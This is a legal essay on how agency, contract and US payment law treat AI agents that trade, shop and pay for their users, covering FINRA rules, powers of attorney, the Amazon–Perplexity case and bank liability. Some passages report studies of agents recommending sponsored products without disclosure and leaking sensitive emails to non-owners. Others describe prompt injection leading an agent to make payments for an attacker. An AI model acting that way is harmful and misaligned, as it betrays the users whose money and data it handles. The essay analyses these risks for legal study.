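American rules let a customer give a broker standing authority to decide what to buy and sell, often with most of the customer's savings, without approving any of the trades beforehand. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, requires in *3260. Discretionary Accounts* that the customer authorise a named individual in writing and that the firm accept the account in writing.

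The rule still requires a designated person at the firm to approve every discretionary order promptly in writing. The firm must also review the accounts frequently for trades that are too large or too numerous for the customer's means. Brokers who earn commissions have a reason to trade too often, so there is a conflict of interest here too. FINRA addresses that conflict by making the firm responsible for checking, since a customer who wanted to check would not have granted discretion.

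A broker may choose the time or price of an order without written authority if the customer has named the security and the amount. This permission expires at the end of the business day unless the customer extends it in a signed document.

A customer can now let an AI agent trade at its own discretion without a broker supervising it. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the American broker Robinhood lets customers connect an agent such as Anthropic's Claude to a separate account, where it can buy and sell shares without asking the customer first. The customer gets a notification of each trade and is responsible for all of them. Finder's *What happens to your money*, which compares brokers' terms, reports that Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the connected agents. Rule 3260 restricts brokerage firms and their representatives.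 A program that the customer connects is neither, so the rule as worded does not require anyone to approve these orders. In October 2026 FINRA was working on guidance about AI tools, but its agenda listed no change to Rule 3260.

### Gifts, sales and mortgages

The rules on powers of attorney also require more than general words for some acts, even when the agent has no conflict. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 model law that many American states have enacted, lets a principal grant an agent power to do everything the principal could do. Under section 201, however, the agent may make gifts, change who inherits a pension or insurance policy, create or revoke a living trust, or give up the principal's right to certain property only if the document expressly grants that power. In the Act's standard form, the principal initials each of these powers separately, below a warning that they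 could significantly reduce the principal's property or change who receives it at death.

Section 201 is stricter when the agent would benefit. Unless the document provides otherwise, an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant cannot use their authority to acquire the principal's property, even if they have an express power to make gifts. These relatives, who are often heirs, are exempt, presumably because many people want them to benefit.

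French law draws a similar line for every kind of agent. Under Article 1988 of the Civil Code, a mandate in general terms covers only acts of administration, such as collecting rent or arranging repairs. An agent needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage property. Article 1155, added in 2016, restates the limit for representatives generally and allows general powers to cover acts that preserve property as well. Under the same article, an agent with a specifically defined power may do only the acts it names and whatever is incidental to them. An agent told to "look after my affairs" could probably buy groceries but not sell a flat.

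None of these rules requires the principal to approve the particular gift or sale. An American can initial the line about gifts in a power of attorney at 60, and the agent can make gifts when the principal is 80 and may no longer be able to consent. People sign these documents partly to prepare for that situation. The formality makes the principal think once about a dangerous class of acts before handing over the power.

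A few acts cannot legally be delegated, however broad the grant of authority. Making a will is a common example. Under section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's performance of such an act does not count as the principal's.

### Does the pattern hold?

A conflict between the agent's interest and the principal's, or the difficulty of undoing the act, can explain why the law requires specific consent to gifts, mortgages and own-account trades, but these reasons don't explain the requirement as well in some other cases.

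The law does not usually require consent to a particular transaction just because the transaction is irreversible. With one signed authorization, a discretionary broker can make irreversible trades that lose half of a customer's savings. The law sometimes accepts even silence as consent to a serious step. American brokerage firms must generally get a customer's affirmative consent before moving an account to another firm, but FINRA allows exceptions for bulk transfers in which customers who do not object count as agreeing, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA trims pre-review of negative-consent bulk transfer letters* (2026).

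The law does not always require consent to the particular transaction when an agent has a conflict of interest. German companies can permit self-dealing in advance, and American clients can agree in advance to cross trades. Mondaq's *Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions Against Registered Investment Advisers* describes a case from August 2025 with both a conflict and a danger of permanent loss. An adviser's president held powers of attorney over five client accounts that allowed transfers of the clients' money to anyone, including the president. The SEC's rules required an independent accountant to conduct a surprise examination of the accounts every year, but did not require the clients to approve each transfer. The adviser paid a $50,000 penalty for never arranging the examinations, although nobody accused it of taking anything.

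A better explanation is that the law requires consent to the particular transaction when nobody else is checking it. An accountant checks the president's transfers, and a supervisor at the firm checks the broker's orders. In an own-account trade, the person who would normally question the price is the one charging it, so the law requires the client's consent. An express grant of authority is enough when the concern is that the principal may not have thought about a class of acts, such as gifts.

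This account also has an awkward exception, which is SIFMA's best argument. A broker who sells a customer bonds from the broker's own stock also sets the price, and doesn't need the customer's consent to do so. Brokers must charge fair prices, and the customer has usually decided on the purchase, but both can also be true of an adviser whose client approves every trade. The different treatment of brokers and advisers comes more from the separate histories of the two statutes than from any principle about consent.

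### An agent paid by the shops

A human assistant who takes the grocer's 5 per cent commission without the user's consent breaches a duty to the user, even when the detergent is a good buy. The user could consent once, for all shops that pay commission, but it is hard to say how much the assistant must disclose first. "Some shops may pay me" is true but tells the user little. If one shop pays 5 per cent and another pays nothing but sells the same detergent for $54, a reasonable user would want to know both facts before letting the assistant choose.

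The same reasoning would apply to an agent platform that earns commission from shops, if the law holds the platform to an agent's duties. Whether it does is uncertain, and some proposals would impose a duty of loyalty by statute. The cross-trade rule is a useful model because it addresses almost the same problem, an intermediary taking money from the other side on many small transactions. A similar rule for shopping would let the user consent once instead of approving each order. It would then require a receipt for every order showing the amount the shop paid ($3 on the detergent), a yearly total, and a reminder that the user can withdraw consent. A program could produce all of this at almost no cost.

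Regulators of investment advisers already treat this kind of payment mainly as a matter of disclosure. National Law Review's *The SEC Still Reads the Fine Print* describes a settlement of 30 October 2026 with Snowden Capital Advisors, whose affiliated broker added a markup to the interest that clients paid on loans. The markup gave Snowden a reason to recommend borrowing. The SEC found that the firm had not fully disclosed this conflict. Without admitting this, Snowden agreed to pay a total of about $365,000 to settle this and other findings. The disclosure charge did not concern whether clients had approved the markup on each loan.

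A platform that sells its own goods is closer to the adviser selling its own shares. Suppose the $75 of printer ink comes from the platform's warehouse, where it has sat unsold for a year. The platform chooses the product, sets the price and benefits from getting rid of it, and the standing instruction gives it a buyer who does not review the purchase. This is almost exactly the dumping that Congress feared in 1940. Requiring consent to every purchase may still be excessive for detergent, because retail prices are easier to compare than bond prices and the user of a shop's own assistant knows whose goods it will offer. The requirement is easier to justify for goods that the buyer cannot return.

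A shop that secretly pays the agent is not an innocent third party, and in English law the principal can generally set the purchase aside.

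## Does agency law apply when the agent is software?

The household's assistant has been human in the examples so far. The rules on authority assume an agent who can agree to do the job, interpret instructions sensibly and be held liable for ignoring them. A program can do the shopping, but neither American nor English law treats it as a person, and lawyers disagree about what that implies. Some regard the program as the user's tool. Others apply agency rules by analogy, though critics think the analogy misleads the people it is supposed to protect.

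### Why a program is not an agent in law

Under the American Law Institute's definition, both sides must assent to an agency relationship, and the agent then owes the principal duties. A program can print the words "I agree", but it takes on no obligation by doing so. The Restatement states in its commentary on section 1.04, which defines a person, that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

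In England, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI and the law in 2025. It started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them. The Commission mentioned giving some systems personality as a future option but did not recommend it.

When the agent is not a person, sellers lose a claim they would otherwise have against the agent. At common law, an agent who exceeds their authority is liable to the third party for breach of a "warranty of authority", an implied promise that they have the power to act for somebody else, as Singapore Law Watch explains. In the leading case, *Collen v Wright* (1857), Wright agreed to lease a landowner's farm to Collen, honestly but wrongly believing that he had the landowner's authority. Collen sued the landowner and lost, and Wright's estate had to compensate him,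 including for the cost of the failed lawsuit. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, the damages can include the profit the third party expected from the deal. The agent is not liable if the principal ratifies the deal, if the agent warned that they gave no such promise, or if the third party knew the agent lacked authority.

Suppose a shop knows it is dealing with somebody's assistant and sells the $140 blender, although the user has done nothing to suggest that the assistant may buy it. The user can refuse the purchase. The shop can then claim its loss from a human assistant, but not from a program, which has no money and has not promised that it has authority to buy. Applying the ordinary agency rules to programs would therefore leave the shop worse off than if it had dealt with a human, unless the law makes the agent platform give that promise instead.

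### Software as the user's instrument

American lawmakers avoided this difficulty long before AI agents began making purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has enacted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Despite the name, the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual.

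The household's program can therefore buy detergent from a shop's website without anyone approving the purchase. Stern and Greenwood say in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that it is well settled that such programs can form contracts for their users. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which also applies in New York. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

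The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which has legal force only where a country enacts it. It attributes the action of an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. The attribution stands even if the result was unexpected.

Treating the program as an instrument removes the seller's problem with the warranty of authority, because the program's order is the user's order. Nobody has to ask whether software can consent or hold a belief. But this approach leaves the user with less protection. When a human assistant buys the blender without asking, the shop must find some ground for holding the user to the sale, such as the user's earlier conduct. If the order counts as the user's own, the shop needs no such ground, and the duty to ask above $80 looks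 like a private setting that failed.

The American statutes do not go quite that far. They establish that a contract can arise without human review, but leave room to argue about which actions count as the user's. A court could decide that a purchase outside the user's recorded limits was not attributable to the user, which would bring back something like authority as part of the test for attribution. The 1999 Act's drafters expected the question to get harder. They thought AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

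### Whose mistake does the law forgive?

Section 10 of the 1999 Act also lets an individual avoid a transaction if they made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent and that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that takes the order immediately. The shopper must promptly tell the seller, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller cannot exclude the rule by contract.

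The rule does not help a user whose own agent bought the wrong ink. It covers only errors made by an individual, and a program is not an individual. The error must also happen in dealings with the other side's program. If the user typed $800 instead of $80 as the price above which the agent must ask for approval, the error was human, but the user made it in an instruction to their own agent, and the shop's system was not involved. Even if a court read the rule more broadly, most online shops show a summary before they take an order, and an agent that clicks past it has had an opportunity to correct the error.

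Section 10 fits much better when the program belongs to the shop. A customer who mistypes a quantity while talking to Amazon's own assistant is dealing with the seller's electronic agent, and could use the rule if the assistant placed the order at once. A customer who makes the same mistake with an independent agent may not have that right. The difference seems to be an accident of timing, because in 1999 it was the shops that used programs, while customers typed in their own orders.

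Section 10 leaves errors outside the rule to the general law, including the law of mistake. American contract law can release a party from a contract because of a serious mistake that only that party made, usually if the other side had reason to know of it or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A shop has no reason to suspect a mistake in an order for $75 of ink, but it might if the order were for 400 cartridges.

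In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. After a technical failure on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that the exchange had broken its contract. To decide whether the trading firm had exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and intended, because the program only followed fixed rules. That reasoning will be harder to apply to an AI agent, whose developer may have no particular purchase in mind.

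An optional provision of the UN model law bars a party from relying on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under such a rule, a shop that records a customer's limits, as Walmart does, would struggle to enforce a blender sale that plainly exceeded them.

### Borrowing from agency law

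The instrument approach settles whether the user owes the price, but it gives little guidance on how well the program should have followed its instructions, because most tools do not choose between brands. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. May the agent use any website? When, if ever, must it report back or ask for consent? May it pass part of the work to another agent? Agency lawyers have answered such questions about people for centuries, and economists have studied why delegation goes wrong. Kolt uses both literatures to describe what can go wrong with AI agents, which have information the user lacks, exercise discretion, and may not serve the user's interests.

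*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) starts from the problem, shared by programmers and lawyers, that no instruction covers everything. Suppose a principal allows an agent up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. An agent who picks the $95 carrier because the postal service has been unreliable has probably acted reasonably and within authority. If the agent spends $150, the principal can recover the extra $50. AI researchers try to fill such gaps by training models to follow the user's likely wishes as well as the literal words.

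Some gaps in instructions are hard even for people to fill. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping program that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. "Buy eggs" probably implies a sensible price, but that price is less obvious after an outbreak of bird flu.

Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected two other parts of agency law, loyalty and disclosure to third parties. Like the assistant who takes the grocer's commission, a disloyal program might find an item at $425 but buy it at $450 because the agent platform has a deal with the seller. Disclosure matters because third parties need to know that there is a principal to decide whether to do business with that person. Riedl and Desai want developers to build both loyalty and disclosure into AI agents.

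Neither article treats a program as equivalent to a human agent. Riedl and Desai explicitly warn against doing so, since a human agent can face financial and even criminal penalties. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for bad agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible and to assign liability for them.

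For household purchases, a court can apply the analogy by asking what a reasonable human assistant would have concluded from the same information, since a program does not believe anything in the sense that section 2.01 of the Restatement requires. Whether the ink was a reasonable purchase would again depend on what information the program had about the user's printer. This may be easier to establish for a program than for a person if the agent platform keeps the logs.

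### The case against the analogy

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law fits AI agents poorly because it assumes one principal instructing one agent, or a chain of such pairs. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the application around it, and the user. The user cannot see or change most of what controls the agent, and often has no contract with the other companies. Outsiders can also interfere by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a tactic that would not work on a human agent.

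They also argue that AI agents cannot perform an agent's duties. On loyalty, they cite a test of 23 language models by Wu and others, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and did not tell users about the sponsorship. On obedience, they describe a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. The law also cannot correct this behaviour as it corrects a person's, because a program has no savings, career or liberty to lose.

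An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, warns that consumers will assume a product called "your agent" owes them loyalty, although the company's terms may narrow any duties it has and cap its liability. The name can also hide whom the agent works for. Someone who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight is, at best, the third party in the transaction, since the agent acts for the airline.

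The best reply to the evidence about behaviour is that it describes particular models, and later ones may follow instructions much better. Human agents also take bribes and fall for tricks, and the law still treats them as agents, imposes the duty and makes someone pay for a breach. The objection that software has no assets is stronger, because improving a model does not give it money. But that is a reason to look for a person behind the program, as several of the critics' own conclusions suggest. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible agent in law is the company providing the service, which would then have to take full responsibility for what its program does.

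Stern and Greenwood, writing from a practitioner's perspective, reach a similar conclusion. They tell companies that a program cannot be a legal agent, "but you might be". To decide whether a company is an agent, a court would consider how the customer configured the program and what the terms provide, among other things. Some companies have already accepted an agency relationship in their terms. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are demanding.

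The two camps disagree less about the law than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that a program cannot owe a duty or pay damages. The analogy to agency is useful for interpreting the user's instruction and judging the purchase, where only the information and the outcome matter. It is a poor guide to who is responsible, because it gives the program a role that only a person or a company can fill.

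### Permission from the user and permission from the shop

A user's grant of authority lets an agent act for the user, but it does not oblige a shop to give the agent access. The most important American case on this so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the AI company that makes the web browser Comet. Comet includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions.

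Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity launched the browser anyway, without the label that would have told Amazon when an AI agent was active. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon because she found that Perplexity had probably entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's.

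The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the appeal court suspended the ban while it considered the case and overturned it on 4 August. The article describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents may use online platforms for their users. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address, and argued that the Assistant has no intention apart from the user's. Amazon replied that the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's.

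In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's Assistant. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in.

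This is close to the instrument approach of the Restatement and the 1999 Act, but the judges kept it narrow. They were interpreting one word, "access", on one set of facts, and said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. They noted that there was almost no case law on who is responsible for what such agents do. Perplexity's argument could also hurt its customers, because if everything the Assistant does is the user's own doing, a user who gets the wrong product will find it harder to blame Perplexity.

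The court also did not hold that a user's permission overrides a shop's refusal. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), it had held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The judges distinguished that case partly because nobody in it had disputed who accessed the computers. They also said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with customers.

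Amazon has since relied on those terms. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Less than two weeks later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court, and in the same week it blocked Meta's agent Muse from its store. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

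Amazon's complaint about identification is essentially Riedl and Desai's point about disclosure, that a shop cannot decide whether to deal with an agent if it cannot tell the agent from a customer. But a shop may also use disclosure to exclude agents that compete with its own, and Amazon has a shopping assistant and a large advertising business to protect.

At a 20 November hearing on Perplexity's request to dismiss Amazon's amended lawsuit, Judge Chesney indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December she had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), and the case continues.

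Amazon could also act against its customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that this may fit agency law better, because principals answer for what their agents do. Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts, but then reversed course. The hacking statute probably does not bar a user's AI agent from the shop, but the user is still exposed because they have promised the shop not to send one.

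### A right to delegate

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes to limit that power. Under the proposal, a user could authorise a program to act as their representative and do only what their account already allows them to do by hand. The user could revoke this permission at any time. The proposal would give no right to scrape a website, defeat its security or ignore its traffic limits.

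The argument is economic. To make its agent work well in a particular shop, a company must spend money adapting it, and the shop can then threaten to block the agent. Zhang and Xu model this as a bargain between the user, the agent's provider and the shop. Each receives the average of what it adds to the total, over every order in which the three could join.

As an invented example, suppose that the user, the provider and the shop together create a value of 90, and that a user shopping by hand creates 30 with the shop. Without the shop's cooperation, the user and the provider can create 60 if the shop cannot block the agent, and nothing if it can. The formula then divides the 90 as follows.

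| | Shop may block the agent | Shop may not block the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | 35 | 45 |
| Agent's provider | 20 | 30 |
| Shop | 35 | 15 |

If adapting the agent costs 25, the provider will do it only where the shop cannot block it. Otherwise the provider expects to get back only 20, so it does not adapt the agent, and the extra value of 60 is never created.

If the right were unconditional, the provider would spend too little on preventing harm, because it does not bear all of it when its agent overloads a website, leaks other people's data or confuses the shop's fraud checks. Zhang and Xu therefore favour what they call certified delegation, under which the shop would have to admit any agent that meets verifiable standards on authorisation, security, record-keeping and use of data, but could still exclude others.

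This is a proposal, and its simulations illustrate the model but do not estimate what would happen in a real dispute. Much would depend on who sets the standards, because large shops could write requirements that only their partners' agents would meet. The proposal does identify what Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over, which is whether the customer has to do the clicking. Nobody disputes that the customer may buy from Amazon.

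### What a power of attorney can require

For human agents, American law already has a limited version of this right. Banks often refused to honour valid powers of attorney, which could leave a family unable to pay an incapacitated parent's bills without going to court. Section 120 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires anyone who receives a properly acknowledged power, normally one signed before a notary, to accept it or ask for more evidence within seven business days. The evidence may be the agent's sworn certification of the facts or a lawyer's opinion, and the recipient must accept the power within five business days of receiving the evidence. If the recipient wrongly refuses, a court can order them to accept the power and pay the legal costs.

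As in Zhang and Xu's certified regime, the third party may check the agent's credentials but may not refuse merely because the principal is acting through an agent. It also need not accept if it knows that the principal has revoked the power of attorney, or believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority. Not every state has adopted this version of the duty to accept, and some apply it only to powers of attorney on the official form.

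An AI agent cannot use section 120, because the Act defines an agent as a person. One reason not to extend the section to software automatically is that a parent with dementia may have no way to reach their money except through an agent, while most people whose AI agent Amazon turns away can open the website themselves. The argument for a similar duty is much stronger for a user who cannot see a screen or use a keyboard and relies on software to shop.

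Even a human agent could not use section 120 to make most shops sell something, because the duty does not apply to anyone who could have refused to deal with the principal in the same circumstances. A bank that already holds the parent's account generally has to follow the parent's instructions, so it must deal with the agent.

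## Do US payment rules treat an agent's payment as authorised by the payer?

In the United States, whether the bank must refund an agent's payment depends on how the agent paid. Two federal rules cover consumer payments: Regulation E applies to debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards. Wire transfers and most payments that businesses order from their banks come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has enacted. Under any of these rules, a payment can count as authorised even though the agent ignored the user's instructions, but the user has more grounds to dispute a credit card payment than a debit card payment.

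### Debit cards and transfers from a bank account

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of Regulation E, defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

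In its official comments, the CFPB applies this to agents who overstep. If a consumer gives an access device to a family member or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given, the consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers until the bank has notice. BankersOnline's *Bank obligation/liability charges under Reg E*, an answer to a question from a bank, describes a customer who gave her daughter her card details only to pay the daughter's legal fees. The daughter also used them to get her boyfriend out of jail. The rule favoured the bank even though the customer had set a clear limit.

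This rule is harsher on the consumer than apparent authority, because the bank only has to show that the consumer handed over the card. There is a practical reason for it. If a mother gives her daughter a card, the bank can't know what she told her daughter, but the mother chose whom to trust and can end the arrangement with a phone call.

The classification affects how much the consumer can lose. Someone who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of noticing normally loses at most $50, and a later report can raise the limit to $500. Consumers risk unlimited loss only if they leave unauthorised transfers on a bank statement unreported for more than 60 days, the regulation's highest tier of liability according to America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*. The bank can't impose any of this liability unless it first gave the consumer certain information, including whom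 to notify, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. None of these limits applies to a payment by someone the consumer gave the card to.

### Whether a program is a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, such as a company or a government agency. A program is neither, so the comment about family members and co-workers doesn't literally describe an AI agent. A court would have to decide how to apply the comment to one.

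The court could treat the agent platform as the person to whom the user gave the card details, since the platform is a company and its program made the payment. The user would then be liable for the blender, but could avoid liability for later payments by telling the bank to stop accepting the platform's payments.

Alternatively, the court could treat the program as the user's instrument, as the Restatement does. The user would still pay for the blender, because the payment would be the user's own and the definition of an unauthorised transfer covers only transfers that somebody else initiates. The choice between the two treatments matters if the user cancels the agent's access and tells the bank, but the program keeps buying. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, raised this possibility in an interview summarised in Realtid's *Bankerna*. A notice that "that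 person" may no longer make transfers has no obvious meaning if there is no other person. A court could reasonably answer that a program running against its user's orders is no longer the user's instrument.

A very literal reader might argue that no person initiated the payment. But a payment that no person initiated can't be unauthorised under this definition, so the user would have no right to a refund however badly the program misbehaved. That result is hard to reconcile with a law meant to protect consumers.

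Treating the platform as the person fits the rule best, because the bank and the consumer keep the positions they have when the agent is human. This doesn't work for a program that users run on their own computers with no company operating it, which is more naturally seen as an instrument. Goodwin reaches much the same result without discussing the definition. It considers users responsible once they hand their credentials to a third party, human or AI, unless the bank has notice of revocation or breaches its own security procedures.

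### An agent under an attacker's control

According to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, argues that a fraudster could empty an account by planting instructions for an AI agent to read, an attack called prompt injection. The group also argues that models' resistance to such attacks is "not nearly good enough".

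If an attacker gets the user's card number out of the agent and spends the money directly, the bank should refund the payment, because the user never gave the attacker the card. The official comments treat a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. In its 2021 FAQs, the CFPB applied this to fraudsters who trick consumers into revealing their account details. The OBA, a bankers' association, told its members that the CFPB's reading of the liability rules was not favourable for banks (OBA, 2022).

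The outcome is much less certain if the attacker persuades the agent to make the payment. The user can argue that the attacker initiated the transfer through the agent. The bank can reply that the platform was deceived into initiating the transfer, with a card the user had given it. Regulation E generally gives consumers no refund when a fraudster deceives them into sending money, and it would be odd if they did better because the fraudster deceived their assistant instead. The user's argument is strongest when the attacker chose the payee, amount and timing, and weak when a misleading advert merely drew the agent to an overpriced shop.

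### What a bank can add by contract

American banks began rewriting their terms in October 2026, soon after Meta released Muse. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab refused to let outside agents log in with customers' credentials. One reason was that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer. The banks also had a commercial reason, since agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1 per cent to ones paying 3.3 per cent or more.

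Wells Fargo put the risk of such agents on its customers rather than blocking them. Its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced that from 24 November the bank may treat requests submitted through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. This largely extends its existing rule for human agents. Under the May version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers authorise every transaction by their delegates, "including those you did not want or intend", until they notify the bank and it has had a reasonable chance to act.

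Citi went further in November, making customers responsible for the harm even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked, Realtid reports. PNC and Citizens adopted similar positions, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, while customers take on no extra liability by using Citi's own AI tools.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, voids any agreement in which a consumer waives the rights it grants. Banks can therefore restate the rule that consumers are liable when an agent exceeds its authority, but they can't make consumers liable for payments that the regulation treats as unauthorised. A consumer whose AI tool leaks card details has not given the card to the thief who uses them. Under the official comments, the bank also can't increase a consumer's liability for negligence, even for writing the PIN on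 the card. Citi's clause is therefore doubtful when a thief uses leaked details, at least for consumer accounts.

Wells Fargo's new requirements raise the same problem in one other respect: customers must withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson explained that customers can revoke permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it. But Regulation E requires only that the consumer notify the bank. Proof may help in a dispute, but a bank that has been notified shouldn't be able to keep charging the customer because the proof is missing.

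### Regular and irregular payments

Regulation E has special protections for payments that consumers authorise in advance, but only if the payments recur "at substantially regular intervals" and need no further action by the consumer. Under section 1005.10, the consumer must sign or similarly authenticate the authorisation and must be given a copy. The consumer can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. If the amount varies, the consumer is entitled to written notice ten days ahead, or can agree to receive notice only when a payment falls outside a set range.

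The rule would cover a $60 detergent subscription charged to the user's bank account on the first of every month. It doesn't cover an agent that orders detergent when the household runs low, even if the agent buys the same amount over a year. Purchases B and C fit the rule even less, because nobody planned them. A user who leaves the timing to the agent therefore loses these protections, although users need a warning more when payments are unpredictable.

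The user can still tell the bank that the agent may no longer pay, but that stops the agent from buying the detergent as well as the blender. A less drastic precaution is to give the agent only a prepaid card loaded with $300 a month. Regulation E generally covers prepaid accounts too, so the user is still liable if the agent exceeds its authority. But the agent can't spend more than the balance unless the account allows overdrafts.

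### Standing authorization for bank debits

Merchants can also take money directly from a bank account, through the network that American banks use for wages, rent and household bills. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, recognised only authorisations for a single debit or for debits at regular intervals until 2021, when it added the "standing authorization" for debits at irregular times.

Nacha's "standing authorization" differs from standing authority, despite the similar name. The consumer gives the merchant general permission once, but must then take a further step to start each debit, such as sending a text message or placing an order in an app. The authorization specifies which steps count. The merchant must keep a record of the general permission and proof that the consumer started each debit.

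If the authorization lists an order from the consumer's AI agent as a step that starts a debit, the agent can probably start one, since it acts for the consumer. If the authorization lists text messages from the consumer's phone and the agent sends one, the merchant has the proof it needs and can't tell that a program wrote the message. But if the merchant's own software calculates that the household has run out of detergent and takes $60, nobody has acted for the consumer, so the debit doesn't qualify under the authorization.

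Regulation E also applies to these debits, but the user has a better argument that the blender payment was unauthorised than with a debit card. The merchant takes the money with an account number, and it isn't clear that giving a merchant this number for a limited purpose means furnishing an access device. If it doesn't, the user can argue that the $140 debit lacked actual authority, provided the user returns the blender and so gets no benefit from it. Under Nacha's rules, the user's bank can return an unauthorised consumer debit to the merchant's bank within 60 days. The merchant would then have to claim the price from the user, and whether the user owes it would depend on the agency rules described earlier.

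### Credit cards

Regulation Z's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) uses the language of agency law. It treats the use of a credit card as unauthorised if the user has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. The cardholder is then liable for at most $50. If the user had any of these kinds of authority, this limit doesn't apply, as the District of Columbia's highest court noted in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995). The regulation doesn't define apparent authority. An official comment, quoted in an opinion on FindLaw, leaves the question to state or other applicable law.

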